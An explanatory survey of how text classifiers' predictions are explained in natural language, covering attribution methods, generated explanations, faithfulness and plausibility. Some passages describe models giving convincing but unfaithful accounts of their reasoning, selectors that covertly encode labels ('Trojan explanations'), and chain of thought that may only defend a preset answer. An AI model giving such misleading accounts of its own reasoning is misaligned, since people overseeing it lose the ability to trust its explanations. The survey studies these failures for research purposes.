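# Explaining classifier predictions in natural language: abstraction, human understanding and faithfulness

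## Classifiers, predictions and explanations in words

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. A language model answering a multiple-choice question is also a classifier, because it must choose one of the options. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, with so many numerical weights that nobody can tell from them why a text got a particular label. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain predictions. Some score each word of the input by its importance, while others give a reason in a sentence.

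Natural-language explanations have spread quickly. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers on interpreting text models, and checked 100 of them by hand. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 in fields other than language processing and computer science, 48.7% of those that used a large language model relied on natural-language explanations, compared with 6.2% of those that did not use one.

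Some classifiers don't need to be explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of postal code sorting, which people let run without explanations either because its errors do little harm or because long experience has shown that it works. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a bank may want a fair loan classifier but have no complete definition of fairness to test it against. Explanations of individual decisions then give people a chance to notice what the tests missed.

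### What comes out of a classifier

A text classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a raw score for each label from the tokens, together called *x*, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a label *c* is usually written *p*(*c* | *x*). The prediction is the label with the highest probability.

One small example will serve throughout. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, take this fragment from a collection of film reviews:

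> handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama

The label in the collection is "negative", but the survey's hypothetical classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18 and "positive" 0.82. The prediction is wrong, and someone might well want to know why.

An answer to that question is a local explanation, which covers one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by stating a pattern in how it treats all reviews that mention acting. A rejected loan applicant or a physician with one patient cares about a single decision and so wants a local explanation, while a scientist who uses a model to study a general phenomenon usually prefers a global one.

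### Two explanations of the same prediction

A token attribution is a local explanation that gives every token a score for its importance to the prediction. For a text of *d* tokens and a chosen label, the result is a list of *d* numbers. Madsen and colleagues colour the words instead of printing scores, so the numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Token | handsome | but | unfulfilling | suspense | drama |
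|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "positive" | +0.36 | −0.02 | −0.16 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

Suppose the model gives an empty text a probability of 0.50 for "positive". The five scores add up to 0.32, the difference between 0.50 and 0.82. According to these scores, "handsome" raised the probability the most, while "unfulfilling" lowered it, but not enough to change the prediction.

Several methods produce such scores, and their results can differ. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes when a token's numerical representation changes very slightly. This method usually keeps only the size of the change, not its direction, so "handsome" and "unfulfilling" could both score highly without any sign that they affect the prediction in opposite ways. A refinement, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative baseline such as an empty text, moves in small steps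 towards the real text and averages the gradients along the way. Its scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline, as in the table (though the method normally uses the model's raw scores rather than probabilities).

LIME, another popular method, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It generates many variants of the review, for example by masking some words, and records the model's probability for each. It then fits a simple statistical model to these results, with one weight per word, and uses the weights as the scores. A penalty in the fitting pushes small weights to zero, so some words get no score and the result is easier to understand.

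A natural-language explanation of the same prediction might read:

> The reviewer praises how the film looks, and the praise outweighs the complaint.

This sentence is also invented. The explanation is itself a piece of writing, unlike an importance score for a whole sentence of a longer text, which is an attribution over larger pieces of text. The classifier may write the explanation if it can produce text, or a second model trained to write such sentences may do so. An explanation written by the classifier is called a self-explanation.

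Nothing in the input corresponds to "praise", "complaint" or "outweighs". The first two are concepts, and the third is a relation between them. Abstraction here means using such concepts and relations in an explanation. An abstract explanation can also contain a general rule. For another fragment, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", Madsen and colleagues give the example "unpredictable comedies are funny", which applies to far more than that one film.

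### Whether an explanation helps, and whether it is true

The sentence about praise and complaint is easy to read, and most readers would accept it even if it were false. It would be false if, for example, the word "drama" occurred mostly in positive reviews in the training data and the model's output depended almost entirely on that word. A reader who sees only the review, the label and the sentence could not tell whether this was the case.

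An explanation can also be faithful to the model but help no one. One example is a printout of every weight in the network, which Madsen and colleagues mention as arguably the least abstract explanation possible. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, and found that they want very little of a full causal explanation. They pick one or two causes out of many, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative, such as why the prediction was "positive" rather than "negative".

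An explanation should help the reader and be true of the model, and showing that it does one does not establish the other. How to test an explanation depends on which of these is being assessed. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three kinds.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. This evidence of usefulness is the most direct and the most expensive to collect.

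*Human-grounded evaluation* still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Researchers may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one.

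*Functionally-grounded evaluation* measures a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of words with a non-zero score, and involves no human participants. It makes most sense when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

Madsen and colleagues later adopted the three names but used the last, "functionally-grounded", more narrowly, for how well an explanation reflects the model. The original meaning also covered measures such as word count, on which a short explanation can do well even if it is false.

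Truth to the model is more commonly called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse in that situation than one that visibly makes no sense.

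Explanations can help people without being faithful to the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a constructed case. In their example, a system highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and they make better decisions as a result. The highlights are useful because their appearance correlates with the model's accuracy, even though they contain nothing true about which words mattered. The case is extreme, but any correlation of that kind, however weak, would raise users' scores a little.

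Jacovi and Goldberg give two rules for testing faithfulness. Researchers should not ask people to judge it, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also should not score explanations against the correct labels, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. A more suitable check for a token attribution, at least in outline, is to delete "handsome", which supposedly mattered most, and see whether the probability of "positive" falls. It is less obvious what to delete when the explanation is a sentence about praise. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation only approximates the process it describes and none would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

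### Explaining a prediction and justifying a label

A sentence with "because" in it can explain either why the model chose a label or why the label is correct. The two are easy to confuse when the prediction is correct. In the running example, "The word *but* turns from a compliment to the verdict, and the verdict is *unfulfilling*" is a good reason to label the review negative, but it does not explain why the model labelled it positive.

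Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), writing about automated decisions that affect people, draw the same distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. The issue is older than neural networks. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the late twentieth century, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, and a user who followed it could judge whether the conclusion was sound. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) argue that this no longer works, because a doctor or an investor will not understand a statistical model however openly it is presented. An account of how the prediction arose therefore does not by itself justify it to them.

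Their remedy is a text that describes the evidence for the prediction rather than how the model works, though the model still determines what the text includes. In a linear classifier, each input feature contributes its value times a learned coefficient. The method compares this contribution with the feature's average contribution for the predicted class. A feature that usually contributes a lot is "normal evidence" if it does so again and "missing evidence" if it does not. A feature that unexpectedly contributes a lot is "exceptional evidence". Templates turn these roles into sentences, and the program adds definitions of the features from Wikipedia.

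Biran and McKeown tested the method by having 33 crowd workers decide whether to buy stocks, with the help of a classifier that predicted from numerical data whether each price would rise or fall. Participants' accuracy was 23.85% with the prediction alone and 29.1% with the written justification. Both figures are low for a two-way choice because participants were usually too cautious to buy, but the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy was measured against what the stock actually did, whatever the classifier had predicted. This measure suits a justification, which is meant to help someone decide well, but it doesn't show how much participants learned about the classifier.

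Researchers use the terms "justification" and "explanation" inconsistently. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) reads Biran and McKeown as treating them as synonyms, while other researchers distinguish between them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature from expert systems onward, warns that justification can become persuasion.

### Explanations after the fact and models built to be interpretable

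A post-hoc explanation comes after the prediction, often from a method outside the model, such as LIME. The alternative is to build a model whose own workings explain its predictions. A short decision tree does this. A network does it partly if it first estimates a few readable features of a review, such as the quality of the acting, and then passes only those to a simple linear formula.

Post-hoc methods are practical because people can apply them to an existing model, including one that has just caused harm, without making its predictions worse. Critics reply that these methods often give false explanations, and that people should not expect to explain a model that was not designed to be explained. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this worry, but argue that somebody still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers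 that govern how strongly a network draws on each token, as a built-in explanation of the model's predictions. Later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights showed what the predictions depended on.

Natural-language explanations do not fit neatly into the division between post-hoc and built-in explanations. Madsen and colleagues discuss sentences that a separate model writes once the label is known, which are clearly post-hoc. Calderon and Reichart count only sentences that a system produces to justify its own prediction, and they class all of these as built in. But their category includes systems that predict first and explain afterwards. In those systems, the prediction cannot have relied on the explanation, even though the same model produced both.

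Madsen and colleagues rank local explanations by abstraction, from token attributions at the bottom to natural language at the top. They write that more abstract explanations are typically easier for people to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

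## How explanation sentences are produced and what they can depend on

A sentence can reflect a classifier's behaviour only if information about that behaviour was used to write it. Methods differ in how much of this information they use, and some use almost none. To compare them, let *f* be the classifier, *x* the input, *y* = *f*(*x*) the predicted label and *e* the explanation.

Two classifiers might both label "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive, one because of the word "handsome" and the other because of "drama". A method that has to explain both labels with the same sentence can give the true reason for at most one of them, and only by luck.

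### A separate generator trained on human explanations

The simplest design uses a second model, *g*, that takes the input and the predicted label and writes a sentence, *e* = *g*(*x*, *y*). In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built such a generator, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). It explains answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. For example, one question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

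Rajani and colleagues first collected explanations from crowd workers. Each worker received a question, its options and the correct answer, highlighted the words of the question that supported the answer, and then wrote a short explanation. For the hamburger question, a worker wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The researchers then trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue a prompt made up of the question, the options, the answer and the word "because". Training made the workers' explanations as probable as possible by maximising

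Σᵢ log *P*(*eᵢ* | *e*₁, …, *eᵢ*₋₁, prompt)

where *eᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the human explanation. Once training is over, the classifier's prediction can take the place of the correct answer in the prompt, and the generator writes a post-hoc explanation of it.

The label is the only fact about the classifier that reaches *g*. If two classifiers *f* and *f*′ give *x* the same label, then *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*, *f*′(*x*)). The reader gets the same sentence whether the model relied on "handsome" or on "drama", or had picked its label by tossing a coin. (If the generator chooses its words partly at random, the sentences may differ, but not because of anything in the classifier.)

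Even the label may have little effect on the sentence. Rajani and colleagues trained another version of the generator that never received the answer, with a prompt that went straight from the options to "commonsense says". In a small random sample of outputs, they found that the two versions often wrote the same sentence, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned. When asked where somebody getting ready for a long hike put his food, the version without the answer produced "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and the version with it produced "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies".

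They also gave crowd workers explanations without the questions and asked them to pick the most appropriate answer. The workers picked the model's answer 42% of the time with both versions of the generator. With human-written explanations, they picked the right answer 52% of the time. Guessing would give about 33% if the workers had three options, as in the main version of the dataset, so neither the generated nor the human-written explanations pointed very clearly to an answer.

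Madsen and colleagues take these results as a sign that the generator may not depend on the answer it receives. If so, CAGE's explanations have lost their only link to the classifier. But the results might also arise because a generator can often predict the right answer from the question, so receiving the answer adds little. Giving the generator a wrong answer and checking whether its sentence changes to fit would be a better test.

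### What human explanations teach

The training formula contains no term for the classifier. A generator that scored perfectly on it would reproduce exactly what the crowd workers wrote, and they had never seen a classifier. They were asked to explain why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, but they were given the correct answer from the dataset instead of a prediction. Madsen and colleagues therefore conclude that such a generator learns how people think rather than how the model works.

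A larger collection of human explanations, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), has the same limitation. It covers natural language inference, the task of classifying a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, with one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowd workers received each pair with its correct label and explained the label. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that someone holding a stick is using their hands.

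Camburu and colleagues encouraged the workers to focus on whatever was not obvious and to leave out anything the two sentences had in common. For neutral pairs, the workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis. These rules make for better justifications, but classifiers don't have to follow them, and they determine what a generator will later mention regardless of what the classifier used.

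Shortcuts are a particular problem. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a network that received only the hypothesis still got 67% of the labels right, because some words are strong hints. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A classifier may well use such shortcuts, but no worker would write "the label is contradiction because the hypothesis contains the word *sleeping*", because the word alone doesn't make two sentences contradict each other. A generator trained on the workers' sentences will therefore hardly ever write this explanation, even when it correctly explains a prediction.

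Camburu and colleagues tested how much shortcuts could help a network write explanations. They trained a network to write an explanation from the hypothesis alone and graded its first 100 outputs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. It scored 6.83 out of 100, while a similar network that only predicted labels got 66 of the same examples right. They saw this as a strength of their dataset, since a model cannot easily write correct explanations by relying on shortcuts. But the result also shows that predicting a label and explaining it well can depend on quite different information. A system could use shortcuts to predict its labels and still write its explanations by comparing the two sentences properly.

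The training data also contain no explanations of mistakes, because the workers explained only correct labels. When the classifier wrongly labels a review positive, as with the review of the suspense drama, the generator will produce the kind of justification that people gave for reviews that really were positive. Yet a developer most needs to know what the classifier did when it is wrong.

### One network for the label and the sentence

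If the same network produces both the label and the explanation, the explanation can depend on more information about the prediction. Camburu and colleagues built such a system for e-SNLI. An encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*). A small classifier computes the label, *y* = *c*(*h*(*x*)), from this list. A text decoder generates the explanation, *e* = *g*(*h*(*x*), *y*), from the same list, with the label as its first word.

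Everything that the classifying part receives is now available to the decoder as well. If *h*(*x*) contained a strong signal for "the hypothesis mentions sleeping", the decoder could in principle put it into words. But nothing in training rewards it for doing so. The system minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

*L* = *α* · *L*(label) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(explanation)

with *α* = 0.6 in the version that Camburu and colleagues chose. One term compares the label with the correct label, and the other compares the sentence with the human explanation. No term compares the sentence with what the classifying part did. The classifier can use some of the numbers in *h*(*x*) and the decoder others, and both errors can still be small.

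The explanations barely reduced accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the 80 pairs the model labelled correctly among the first 100, and found only 34.68% of them correct. They excluded wrongly labelled pairs, reasoning that an explanation of a wrong label could not be correct. "Correct" therefore means that the explanation gives a good reason for the true label, so the figure is not evidence for or against faithfulness.

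Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) got much better sentences from a simpler method in *WT5?!*. They used T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another, so it classifies a review by writing "positive" or "negative". When the word "explain" comes before the input, their model writes the label and then a reason, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so the explanation can depend on the label and on the internal computations that led to it.

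Narang and colleagues had five crowd workers judge whether the explanation supported the predicted label in each of 100 examples per dataset. On e-SNLI, a majority of the workers approved 90% of the explanations from the largest model (11 billion parameters) and 78% of the human-written ones. On the CommonsenseQA explanations, the figures were 30% for the model and 16% for people. Some of the human explanations in that dataset are nonsense, such as "health complications" as the reason for filling a printer with ink.

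These ratings measure plausibility, since the raters knew nothing about how the model arrived at its labels. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. Two of their other experiments make this easier to believe. When they kept all the labels in the e-SNLI training data but only 100 of the human explanations, the model's accuracy stayed about the same, so it evidently did not need much practice in explaining in order to classify well. They also trained the model on a second inference dataset without human explanations, and raters approved 82% of the explanations it wrote there. These results are consistent with a model that has learned a general way of defending labels and applies it to any label, though they do not prove that it works this way.

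### Writing the explanation before the label

Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order. One network generates an explanation from the input, *e* = *g*(*x*), and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone, *y* = *s*(*e*). The classifier is both networks together, *f*(*x*) = *s*(*g*(*x*)).

This design guarantees that two inputs that lead to the same sentence get the same label, because the input can affect the label only through the sentence. Accuracy fell by about two points, to 81.71% in the better of two versions, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when such a system predicts a correct label, one can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons.

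The guarantee is weaker than it looks because an explanation's wording can reveal the label. Explanations of neutral pairs often say that one thing does not imply another, and explanations of entailment often contain the word "implies". Camburu and colleagues found that a network could recover the correct label from a human explanation 96.83% of the time without seeing the premise or the hypothesis. Later researchers call this problem label leakage and measure it. Explanations that fit more than one label are rare in the dataset. For example, "A woman is a person" explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

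Kumar and Talukdar (2020) point out in *NILE* that the network *g* must determine the correct label before it can generate an explanation of it. It may do this in a way that never appears in the text, and then generate a sentence in the style that goes with that label. The network *s* only has to detect the style. In that case the label depends on the sentence, as the guarantee requires, but the reason given in the sentence has no influence on the outcome. Kumar and Talukdar therefore think that such explanations resemble post-hoc ones, even though they are generated before *s* predicts the label.

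There is evidence that something similar happens with highlighted words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which a "selector" picks words from the text and a "predictor" chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers had called the highlighted words a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. But a selector could determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a way that readers do not expect.

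To test whether such codes were possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the system's label from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On short film reviews with two labels, the network predicted 52% to 63% of the labels correctly, depending on how the original system had been trained, compared with 50% for guessing. On news stories with four topics, it predicted 35% to 42% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. These modest gains show that the positions contain usable information and that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using it, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that they do not prove it does.

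A selector can also mislead without using a code. In an invented review, someone calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The selector might choose a label because of "Iran" and then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, if that word reliably leads the predictor to the same label. A reader would see a sensible highlight and not learn that "Iran" had determined the label.

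Jacovi and Goldberg experimented only with highlighted words, but the argument carries over to written explanations. A sentence can encode a label in more ways than a set of highlighted positions can, because its length, grammar and wording can all vary. Whether or not the sentence encodes the label, the step from the input to the sentence remains unexplained. A loan applicant who reads "rejected because the income is unstable" can dispute whether an unstable income should lead to rejection, but can't tell from the sentence why the system described the income as unstable.

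There is no guarantee at all if the final classifier also receives the original input, so that *y* = *s*(*x*, *e*). Rajani and colleagues set up CAGE's main experiments this way because they wanted the explanations to improve accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy on development data from 63.8% to 72.6% on the first version of CommonsenseQA, but on a harder version with five options, accuracy was 55.7% with explanations and 56.7% without them. Many of the questions that the classifier got wrong on the harder version had an explanation that contained the correct answer. One explanation said that a dresser drawer was the only place to store linens, but the classifier did not choose "dresser drawers". Still, the classifier does generally use the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues replaced the explanations for 50 examples with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%.

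### One explanation for each possible label

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE so that an explanation's influence on the prediction could be tested. It has three generators, one for each label in natural language inference, each trained only on human explanations for its label. For every sentence pair, the generators write one explanation supporting entailment, one supporting contradiction and one supporting "neutral". A final network then scores each label, and the system shows the explanation for the highest-scoring label.

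Because all three styles are now present every time, a generator's style can no longer reveal the label, and the final network has to choose between the explanations. When it receives only the three explanations, its accuracy on the test data is between 84% and 88%, depending on how it combines them. A comparable classifier that does not use explanations reaches 91.49%. Kumar and Talukdar recovered most of the difference by also giving the final network the premise and the hypothesis. However, the network could then use a sentence's style to identify it as an explanation of entailment, and determine directly from the premise and hypothesis whether entailment held, without using what the explanation said.

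To fix this, they also trained the network to score each pair's own explanation above explanations drawn at random from other pairs with the same label. The borrowed explanations had the right style but the wrong content, so the network could not tell them apart from the pair's own explanation by style alone.

They then tested the system with and without this extra training. The table gives the accuracy of the version that scores each explanation separately, in per cent:

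| What the final network received | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence pair and its own explanations | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| The sentence pair, no explanations | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| The explanations, no sentence pair | 69.4 | 46.1 |
| The sentence pair and explanations borrowed from other pairs | 88.1 | 35.3 |

Without the extra training, accuracy barely fell when the explanations described different people doing different things. The network had used the explanations as little more than markers for the three labels. After the extra training, such mismatched explanations reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

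Deleting the explanations would not have revealed this, because both systems fall to 33.8% without them. A network that scores each explanation separately cannot tell the labels apart when there are no explanations. Deleting the sentence pair instead even makes the system without extra training look better, because its explanations alone lead to the right label more often. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that a useful test has to start from a specific suspicion about what the system might be doing instead of reading the explanation.

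NILE's label therefore does depend on the content of the explanations, which is true of few other designs. Kumar and Talukdar warn that their fix leaves room for other biases. The displayed sentence also only partly explains the label, because NILE chooses a label only if the other two score lower, and the reader does not see the explanations written for them. The generators were still trained on explanations from people who had never seen a classifier, so how they get from the input to a sentence is as unclear as before.

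### Putting measurements into words

A different approach first applies a method *m* to the classifier to measure something about the prediction, such as a token attribution, *S* = *m*(*f*, *x*, *y*). A "verbaliser" *v* then turns the numbers into a sentence, *e* = *v*(*x*, *S*). If one classifier relied on "handsome" and another on "drama", a good attribution method would produce different scores for the two classifiers, so the sentences could also differ.

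In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, a study of text classifiers, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) discuss the faithfulness of the two steps separately. The scores may misrepresent the classifier, which no verbaliser can repair, and the sentence may misrepresent the scores, for example by naming a word that is not in the text or turning a negative score into a positive one. They call agreement between the sentence and the scores "explainer-faithfulness", which does not guarantee that the sentence is true of the classifier.

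A sentence that listed every score would be unreadable, so the verbaliser must omit most of them. Feldhus and colleagues measure coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words mentioned in the sentence. In the invented scores for the suspense drama, the absolute values add up to 0.68, and "handsome" and "unfulfilling" account for 0.52. An explanation that mentions only these two words has a coverage of 0.52 / 0.68, or about 76%.

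One of their verbalisers searches for single words and short phrases with high scores, then inserts them into a template sentence stating that they were the most important for the prediction. This method cannot misreport the scores, but it gives no more information than colouring the words by score would. The other verbaliser is the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Its prompt explained the task and gave each word of the text with its score in brackets. The participants in the study preferred GPT-3.5's sentences, which summarised the text, associated words with the topic and added general knowledge.

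GPT-3.5 did not always follow the word scores. For a news story that the classifier had correctly labelled "Business", it named "group" and "growth" as important words, although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. Both words are typical of business news, so the language model seems to have filled in what a sensible classifier would have used. A newer model may well copy scores more carefully, but any part of a sentence that goes beyond the scores still needs checking.

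The measured quantity need not be a score for a word. Wojciechowski and colleagues (2024) start from the influential neurons of an image classifier. This can bring facts about the inside of a network into the explanation, but it adds a step that can go wrong. "Handsome" is already a word, whereas somebody or something has to decide what a neuron stands for before a sentence can mention it. (Other tools put a language model's internal activations into words directly.)

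Putting measurements into words can fail badly even when researchers control the measurement. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, built a classifier that recognises seven emotional expressions in photographs of faces. It first gives each of a set of facial movements, such as raised cheeks or a lowered jaw, a number *z* between 0 and 1 for how active it is. It then predicts the emotion from these numbers alone. A small language model receives the same numbers and writes which movements the face shows and which emotion they indicate.

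To test whether the text depends on the numbers, the researchers set the number for one movement to 0, as if it were absent from the face, and had the language model write its explanation again. If so, the movement should disappear from the text. With a language model that had simply learned to name the active movements, this happened only 6% of the time. Huynh and colleagues explain that the model chose movements based on which ones usually occur together and which ones go with an emotion. For example, if it writes that a face looks happy, it can add raised cheeks whether or not the classifier found any.

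The system restricts what the language model can write. Before the language model chooses each token, the system adds *β* · min(*z* − ½, 0) to the raw score for the name of every movement, where *β* is a positive constant. This leaves the score unchanged for an active movement, with *z* above ½, and lowers it by *β*/2 for an absent one, with *z* = 0, which makes the absent movement's name very unlikely. The system also fills in the classifier's predicted emotion at the end, so the language model can't state a different one.

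With these restrictions, a movement that counted as a cause of the emotion disappeared from the text in 62% of the cases in which the researchers removed it. When they removed an irrelevant movement, the text kept the relevant ones in 64% of cases. Both figures are averages over five training runs. Huynh and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to movements that the language model hadn't mentioned in the original text, and which therefore couldn't disappear from it.

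That is a large improvement on 6%, but the restriction only stops the language model from naming movements that are absent. The model can still name movements that are present but played no part in the prediction. A typical explanation of a happy face names a lowered jaw, raised corners of the mouth and pressed lips, but only the raised corners are among the two movements that the researchers' own reference list gives for happiness. To connect the movements with the prediction, Huynh and colleagues used a separate part of the training to adjust the classifier to fit the explanations they wanted. It penalised the classifier if removing a listed cause left the score for an emotion unchanged, or if removing anything else changed it.

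The classifier was also weak. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.20 out of 1 across the seven expressions. The sentences followed a fixed pattern. The experiment is best read as showing that fluent text about a measurement can be nearly independent of it, and that limiting the available words can remove much of the problem.

### Describing many predictions at once

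All the designs so far explain one prediction from one input. A describer can instead receive a group of inputs and the classifier's labels for them, and state a pattern: *e* = *d*((*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)), …, (*xₙ*, *f*(*xₙ*))). *MaNtLE* (Menon et al., 2023) takes this approach.

The describer still receives only labels, as CAGE does, but it receives many of them. Two classifiers that agree about the suspense drama will disagree about other reviews if one relies on "handsome" and the other on "drama". Given enough reviews with and without these words, a describer could write "reviews that mention drama come out positive" about one classifier and not the other. It needs no access to the network's internals, and it does not have to learn from human explanations, because researchers can invent classification tasks whose rule they know and train the describer to state the rule.

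But it can only find patterns in the chosen group. If every review that contains "drama" also happens to be short, we can't tell from the labels whether the classifier responds to the word or to the length. A pattern can also hold for the group but not for the prediction being explained. If 18 of 20 reviews with the word "drama" are classified as positive because of that word, the suspense drama review may still be one of the other two. The sentence would then describe the classifier correctly but give the wrong reason for that prediction.

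### Asking a language model to explain itself

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question can also write a self-explanation when prompted. This doesn't require training a separate generator or collecting explanations for the task, and it works just as well for open questions with no fixed set of labels.

If the request for an explanation comes after the answer, the model writes the explanation from the question, its own answer and the request. As with CAGE, *e* = *g*(*x*, *y*), except that *g* is now the same model that chose *y*. While the conversation continues, the model can also use the internal results of its earlier computation, as in the system of Narang and colleagues. In a new conversation that contains only the text of the question and the answer, those results are gone. Beyond that text, the model can use only what its weights allow it to reconstruct about how it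 would answer such a question.

When two language models are compared as classifiers, each writes its own explanations, so they may well explain the same answer in different sentences. The difference may only reflect the phrases or kinds of argument each model tends to use. It is evidence of faithfulness only if it matches a difference in how the models reached their answers. The models can also write a good justification without any information about their own computation, because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people often give reasons for answers.

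If the request comes first, the model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then answers. The text can then influence the label, which an explanation written after the answer cannot do. But the model still has the question in front of it when it answers, so *y* = *f*(*x*, *e*), and it can ignore its own text, as CAGE's classifier did when it passed over the dresser drawers. It may also have settled on an answer before writing, in which case the text is a defence of that answer, much as Kumar and Talukdar suspected of networks that explain first. NILE prevented this by training with borrowed explanations, but an ordinary prompt includes nothing like that training. Researchers have to test how much the reasoning mattered afterwards, by changing the text or the question and checking how the answer responds.

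## What a sentence can say that word scores cannot

Written explanations often depend only loosely on the classifier. People use them anyway, partly because a sentence can express kinds of reasons that a list of word scores cannot.

### What makes an explanation abstract

An explanation is abstract to the extent that it uses concepts, relations or rules that are not pieces of the input. A concept is a property that a text can have whatever words it uses. Formally, it is a function *c* from texts to values, such as one where *c*(*x*) is 1 if *x* contains praise and 0 otherwise. "A handsome film" and "I laughed until I cried" share no words, but *c* is 1 for both. A relation connects two or more words or concepts. A rule specifies what happens to every input that meets some condition, including untested ones.

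An explanation can be abstract in one respect and concrete in another. "The label is positive because *handsome* outweighs *unfulfilling*" takes two words from the review and connects them with a relation that is not in the review.

Calderon and Reichart use a broader definition. They treat a model as a process that leads from one state to another, usually from a text to a label. An explanation can describe each state in more or less detail. For example, it can present the input as the full text, a summary or a list of concepts. The right level of detail depends on the reader. A developer may want an explanation in terms of single neurons, which would mean nothing to most users. Scores for every token can also overwhelm users, especially when the text is long.

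### Two classifiers with the same word scores

Suppose that one very simple classifier labels a text positive only if it contains both "funny" and "moving", while another needs only one of these words. Both output 1 for positive and 0 otherwise. The text to explain is "funny, moving", and the baseline is an empty text. The outputs for every set of words that could remain are:

| Words kept | Both words needed | Either word enough |
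|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "funny" | 0 | 1 |
| "moving" | 0 | 1 |
| "funny" and "moving" | 1 | 1 |

SHAP is a popular attribution method that estimates Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. As Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, describe it, SHAP simulates the absence of tokens and averages how much the output rises when a token joins different subsets of the others. With two words, "funny" can join either an empty text or a text that already contains "moving", and each case counts for half. If *v* is the output for the words kept, then

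*φ*(funny) = ½ · [*v*(funny) − *v*(none)] + ½ · [*v*(both) − *v*(moving)]

For the classifier that needs both words, the score for "funny" is ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5. For the classifier that needs only one, it is ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.5. The calculation for "moving" is the same, so both words score 0.5 in both classifiers. The average does not show that "funny" makes a difference only when "moving" is present in the first classifier, and only when it is absent in the second.

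Yet "both words are needed" and "either word is enough" are different explanations. Knowing which one is true, unlike knowing only the two scores, lets a reader predict the label of a text that contains only "funny".

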